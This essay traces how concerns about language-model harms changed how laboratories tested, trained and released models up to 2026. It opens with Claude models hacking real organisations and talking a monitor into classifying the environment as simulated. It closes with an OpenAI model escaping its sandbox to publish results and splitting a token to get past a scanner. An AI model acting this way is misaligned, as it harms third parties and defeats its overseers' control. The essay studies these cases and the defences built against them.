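By 2026 language models could work for hours on their own, and some had caused real damage without anyone intending it. In September Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

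The company studied three of the incidents in depth. It reran the models from chosen points in the record, sometimes after changing the evidence given to them.

| Model | How it treated the real internet | What happened in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Insisted that it was a simulation | Usually kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Tested it and wrongly decided that it was a replica, then stopped on learning the truth | Kept attacking in most reruns |
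| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was a permitted target | Attacked much less often when clues showed that it had no permission |

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic the most. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on. Its reasoning also led an automated monitor to classify the environment as simulated, so that monitor would have missed the incident, though others would have caught it.

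In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute had separately reported trouble with Mythos 5 in exercises where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people or organisations.

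These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a system built on a language model cannot be dangerous in itself. They do not refute the narrower reply from the 2019 forum, because developers now add reinforcement learning to the original training on text, and these models were using software tools to carry out tasks. That combination is closer to what Christiano feared in 2016. Bender and Koller's argument also concerned systems that learn from text alone, and Mythos 5's entry into a company's database matters to that company whether or not the model understands what a password is.

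The evidence for what Hubinger and his co-authors feared is weaker. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies of a model and no attempt to avoid oversight. The models went too far in trying to finish an exercise, which is different from hiding a goal until training ends. There was weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, but this falls well short of showing a plan to deceive. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and had earlier described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures.

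METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave an outside opinion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

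Limited ability may stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. A developer can forecast a larger model's loss before training it, but METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low depends on what that model will be able to do.

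## How did these concerns change what laboratories did?

Between 2019 and 2022, several large laboratories changed how they tested, trained and released language models. Sometimes the people responsible named the earlier work or incident that prompted a change. In other cases, the only evidence of influence is that the change came after earlier work or an incident and resembled a response to it. Commercial motives are often a competing explanation, especially for the decision to stop publishing the most capable models.

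### Facebook's attacks on its own chatbots

Tay's influence is easiest to document at Facebook. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) cited the attacks on Tay as an example of people exploiting a program's weaknesses to make it produce offensive language. They wanted a classifier that could label messages as offensive or safe even when people tried to exploit its weaknesses.

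Researchers started with a version of BERT fine-tuned on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then paid crowd workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant unsuitable for a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Workers could score up to five points in a round, with two attempts at each point. After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and invited workers to attack again.

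| Round | Workers' average score out of 5 | Attacks containing profanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.2% |
| Replies within a conversation | 2.89 | 1.6% |

When other workers wrote offensive messages without having to fool a classifier, 18.2 per cent of the messages contained profanity. The attackers had learned to avoid swear words and relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. For the last row of the table, they had to continue a conversation. Their scores rose again because some replies are offensive only in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

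The tougher classifier also wrongly flagged more inoffensive messages. On the original Wikipedia comments, the share of flagged messages that were offensive fell from 85 to 71 per cent over the three rounds.

A year later, an overlapping team collected 5,784 conversations in which workers tried to goad the chatbots themselves into saying something unsafe (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*). The workers at first tended to use obscenities, which existing classifiers caught easily. The team then told them to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead, and the bots gave more unsafe replies.

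The team trained a classifier on these conversations and attached it to Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot, which had been trained on text from Reddit. If the classifier flagged the user's message or the bot's draft reply, the program changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. Three people then judged each system's replies in 180 hostile conversations that the team had kept out of training.

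| System | Replies judged safe |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% |
| GPT-2 | 59.4% |
| BlenderBot with the 2019 classifier | 78.2% |
| BlenderBot with a newer classifier, not trained on attacks against bots | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot with the classifier trained on those attacks | 94.4% |

People found the safest version about as engaging as BlenderBot alone, but about one in 18 of its replies was still unsafe. The test and training conversations also came from the same exercise, so attackers with new methods might have had more success.

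In 2017, Henderson and colleagues proposed using a second model to check a chatbot's replies, and both Facebook teams cited their paper. The paper may have given the teams the idea, but that is only a guess, because Xu and colleagues describe such filters as a classic approach.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that anyone who downloads a published chatbot and its classifier can leave the classifier out. They therefore tried to build caution into the chatbot itself by replacing offensive replies in its training data with changes of subject. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can use the simpler solution of a classifier, because users can't remove it.

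### Google keeps Meena private

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) explains that crowd workers marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit many other remarks, while an answer that mentions Roger Federer is both sensible and specific. Neither measure would penalise an insult that was sensible and specific. Meena averaged 79 per cent across the two measures, and people averaged 86 per cent.

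Google did not let the public try Meena. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that this was because of unsolved safety and bias problems, and that the company might give researchers the model itself in the coming months. In *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*, an MIT Technology Review journalist brought up Tay and wrote that Google's caution was probably a good thing. Google's announcement did not mention Tay.

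There is better evidence that GPT-2 influenced Meena. 9to5Google (2023) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Meena's developers had wanted a limited release like OpenAI's, and that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The developers had therefore taken GPT-2's staged release as a precedent for publishing more than their managers wanted.

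The same Journal report also suggests a self-interested motive. According to TipRanks' *Google stalled release of chatbot for years, WSJ reports*, the company feared for its reputation and its search advertising business. A chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertisements.

Competition later put pressure on Google's standards. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, told colleagues they might have to compromise to release products faster. Products would still need a full score on child safety, but 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on fairness. Google's safety concerns may have been sincere in 2020, but the company could act on them more easily when it had little to gain from a launch.

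### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, included a section on the model's possible harms. The researchers had asked people to distinguish news articles of about 500 words written by GPT-3 from ones written by humans. People were right 52 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing. When the articles came from a deliberately bad model, they were right 88 per cent of the time. The researchers called GPT-3's ability to produce such convincing text a concerning milestone.

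For the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's researchers reused the GPT-2 report's classification of attackers and kept watching the same kinds of forum. Since the spring of 2019 they had found fewer experiments with misuse and no successful ones. Threat analysts told them that state-backed groups had not visibly changed their operations either. One likely reason was that language models were unreliable. If a propaganda bot writes nonsense in 1 post out of 100, its owner still has to pay someone to read all 100.

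The researchers also tested GPT-3 for bias. They gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and for 83 per cent of these it gave a higher probability to a male word than to a female one. If the researchers' formula uses natural logarithms, male words were typically about three times as probable, and adding "competent", as in "The competent detective was a", raised the ratio to more than eight. Adding "incompetent" left it almost unchanged. In text the model generated, words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often near mentions of Islam than near mentions of other religions.

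On 11 June 2020 OpenAI began limiting access in a new way, by offering GPT-3 through an interface (an API). Customers could send text to the model and receive its continuation, but they did not get the weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would pay for its research, the model was too expensive for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer.

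In explaining its API, OpenAI recalled that misuse had been one of its main worries about GPT-2, and pointed out that misuse is hard to prevent once anyone can download a model. OpenAI updated the page with this explanation in September, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* had already quoted the point about misuse when it reported the launch, so OpenAI did not add that reason later.

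Customers needed OpenAI's approval to launch an application. Reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with abuse. They were most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A customer could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, limiting its length or restricting the subject. The review let OpenAI stop customers from building the kind of easy message-writing service that Solaiman and colleagues had feared in 2019, though OpenAI did not say that this fear had prompted the rule.

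The interface left open who should be allowed to study the model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3. Participants agreed that the interface made the model easier to control, but asked how enough outsiders could probe it for dangers. OpenAI had already received tens of thousands of applications for its academic programme and had admitted very few researchers. Some participants thought a developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, about as long as OpenAI had held back GPT-2. They wanted leading laboratories to use that time to set norms.

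Concern about harm shaped access to GPT-3 more than the model itself. In its 2022 review of lessons learned, OpenAI admitted that it had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic text from the training data as aggressively as it might have. It filtered more for later models.

### Safety or money?

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one. TechTalks saw clear signs that the laboratory was becoming, at least in part, a product company. In May 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI. In September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). The commercial explanation is that OpenAI kept the weights private because few people would pay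 for a model they could download for free.

OpenAI never denied the commercial motive and listed it first. The disagreement is about whether safety also affected the decision. The company's later behaviour doesn't settle this. OpenAI (2024) said in a submission to the US government that it had published the weights of some models, including the speech transcription model Whisper, but offered its flagship models only through its own services. The flagship models were both the easiest to misuse and the most valuable to a competitor, so either motive would lead to the same policy.

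GPT-2 is a better test of whether safety concerns influenced OpenAI. They probably did in 2019, because the company had no product to protect when it held the model back, and it published the weights after finding little misuse. Reviewing customers' uses of GPT-3 also cost OpenAI sales, although it protected the company's reputation. But a business that depends on selling access always has a reason to keep its weights private, even if the model is safe. Commercial interest therefore explains why GPT-3's weights stayed private better than it explains the early restrictions on customers.

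Keeping the weights closed had some of the promised benefits, whatever the motive. OpenAI told the government that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models. If the hackers had been running the models on their own computers, OpenAI would not have seen them. They could still use another developer's published model, so the benefit depends partly on how far published models lag behind OpenAI's.

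### From preference training to InstructGPT

OpenAI's experiments with human choices led directly to a product. The GPT-3 paper had already named learning from people as a promising next step, citing the 2019 work on style and summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their method follows that work and the 2020 work on summaries. They applied the method to whatever users asked for and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

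The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train the model further, as in the summary experiments. Most of the prompts came from people trying earlier versions through OpenAI's interface, so selling access had also given the team realistic examples to work with.

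Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information the user had supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

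The effect on harmful output was smaller. On RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Without that instruction it did no better, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions more faithfully. InstructGPT showed no improvement on two tests of bias.

The labelling instructions affected how the model behaved, as they had in 2019. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result. The team suspected that it hedged too much because they had told labellers to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise.

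Training on preferences also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax" and worry that developers will avoid safety methods that cause large losses. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary next-token training into the final stage. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

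Ouyang and colleagues were careful to specify whose preferences the model had learned. Their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts. The first people on the waiting list for access had been OpenAI employees. None of these groups represented everyone the model might affect.

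In its 2022 review, OpenAI said it had originally developed InstructGPT to make progress on long-term alignment, not for commercial reasons, and that developers then overwhelmingly preferred the result. Some alignment researchers were unconvinced because they thought InstructGPT was a better product but did nothing about systems able to deceive their makers. Ouyang and colleagues accepted part of this criticism, writing that their approach did not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. They thought that working on existing models at least showed them what worked.

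### DeepMind takes up language

DeepMind's research on this subject was linked to OpenAI's through Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate and the 2019 preference experiments at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind. There he co-authored *Alignment of Language Agents* (March 2021), which examined what can go wrong when designers accidentally give a language system the wrong goal, including deceptive or manipulative language, harmful content and exploitation of flaws in the objective. Five years earlier, *Concrete Problems* had rated systems that only advise people as low-risk, but researchers in the same tradition were now treating text as a way to do harm in itself. OpenAI's work probably influenced DeepMind's directly, but this is an inference from Irving's move.

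In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a taxonomy that grouped 21 risks from language models into six areas. Most of these areas had appeared separately in earlier research.

| Area in the taxonomy | Earlier work on a similar concern |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Hovy and Spruit's paper on exclusion, tests of GPT-2's stereotypes, RealToxicityPrompts |
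| Leaks of private or dangerous information | Extraction of contact details from GPT-2 |
| Misinformation | GPT-2's false answers to factual questions |
| Malicious uses | The 2018 *Malicious Use* report and the GPT-2 release reports |
| Harms from human-like conversation | Henderson and colleagues on chatbots that talk to vulnerable people |
| Automation, unequal access and environmental damage | *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* |

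The works in the right-hand column cover subjects similar to the taxonomy's, but that does not prove that each one shaped it. The taxonomy's own influence is easier to show, since within months Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI referred readers to it for a thorough review of the risks.

### The departures that led to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with a group of former colleagues. The group included Jack Clark, who had helped plan the release of GPT-2; Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who had worked on GPT-3; and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had measured the scaling laws.

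In later interviews, Amodei has said that the group believed models would keep getting more capable as they grew, but that greater size would not give them good values, so developers also had to work on safety. He has said that it made more sense to pursue this vision in a new company than to keep arguing with OpenAI's leaders about theirs. He has denied that they left because of the deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling GPT-3, which he had helped to commercialise.

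People close to OpenAI have described strong disagreements with its leaders, mostly over safety but also over how they ran the company. All these accounts date from after the split, and the version given by Anthropic's founders also helps distinguish their company from a competitor. Some people who cared about safety stayed at OpenAI. Its main alignment team had seven members at the time of the split, and in 2022 four of them still worked there and none worked at Anthropic.

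In Anthropic's first alignment paper, published in December 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed using language assistants as a testing ground for alignment research. They said an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. According to Ouyang and colleagues, Askell's team studied some simple methods and how their results changed with model size, which combined the founders' interests in alignment and scaling. Ouyang's team at OpenAI adopted the three adjectives as its own goals for a model, so the two companies were still exchanging ideas after the split.

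In 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant on human preferences and had crowd workers try to provoke it into harmful replies. The preference training came from work Anthropic's founders knew from OpenAI. The attacks resembled those Facebook's researchers had organised, but by 2022 this kind of deliberate testing, known as red-teaming, was common in the field.

### Restricted models in 2026

By 2024 OpenAI had a written release policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it rated models' risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons as low, medium, high or critical. It promised to deploy a model only if safeguards reduced its risk to medium or below. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI presented the GPT-2 release, the GPT-3 interface and the framework as parts of one history. The submission is good evidence of how OpenAI saw its policies, but a company has reason to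 make its past look consistent, and in 2025 a former policy leader publicly disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-2.

Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos models in 2026. In *I take responsibility*, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access.

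GPT-2's university partners studied what the model might do, whereas Anthropic's partners could use Mythos to strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar. GPT-2's release may have influenced Anthropic's founders, but it is not part of the reported explanation. Amodei described a "race to the top", in which a company shows its competitors how to build AI responsibly. He said this works only if the company is at the frontier, an argument also found in OpenAI's 2018 Charter.

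Amodei estimated that the delay had lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, delaying Mythos is better evidence of a safety motive than keeping GPT-3's weights closed, because Anthropic gave up sales by waiting. But he was defending the company against a critic, and outsiders cannot check his estimate. The lead did prove short in at least one area, as by October Anthropic was reporting that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

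OpenAI paused staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the model often kept looking for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped.

In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, as part of a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that was supposed to isolate it, then submitted its results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

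In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, and wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

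After pausing access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it until a user has looked at it. When the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.
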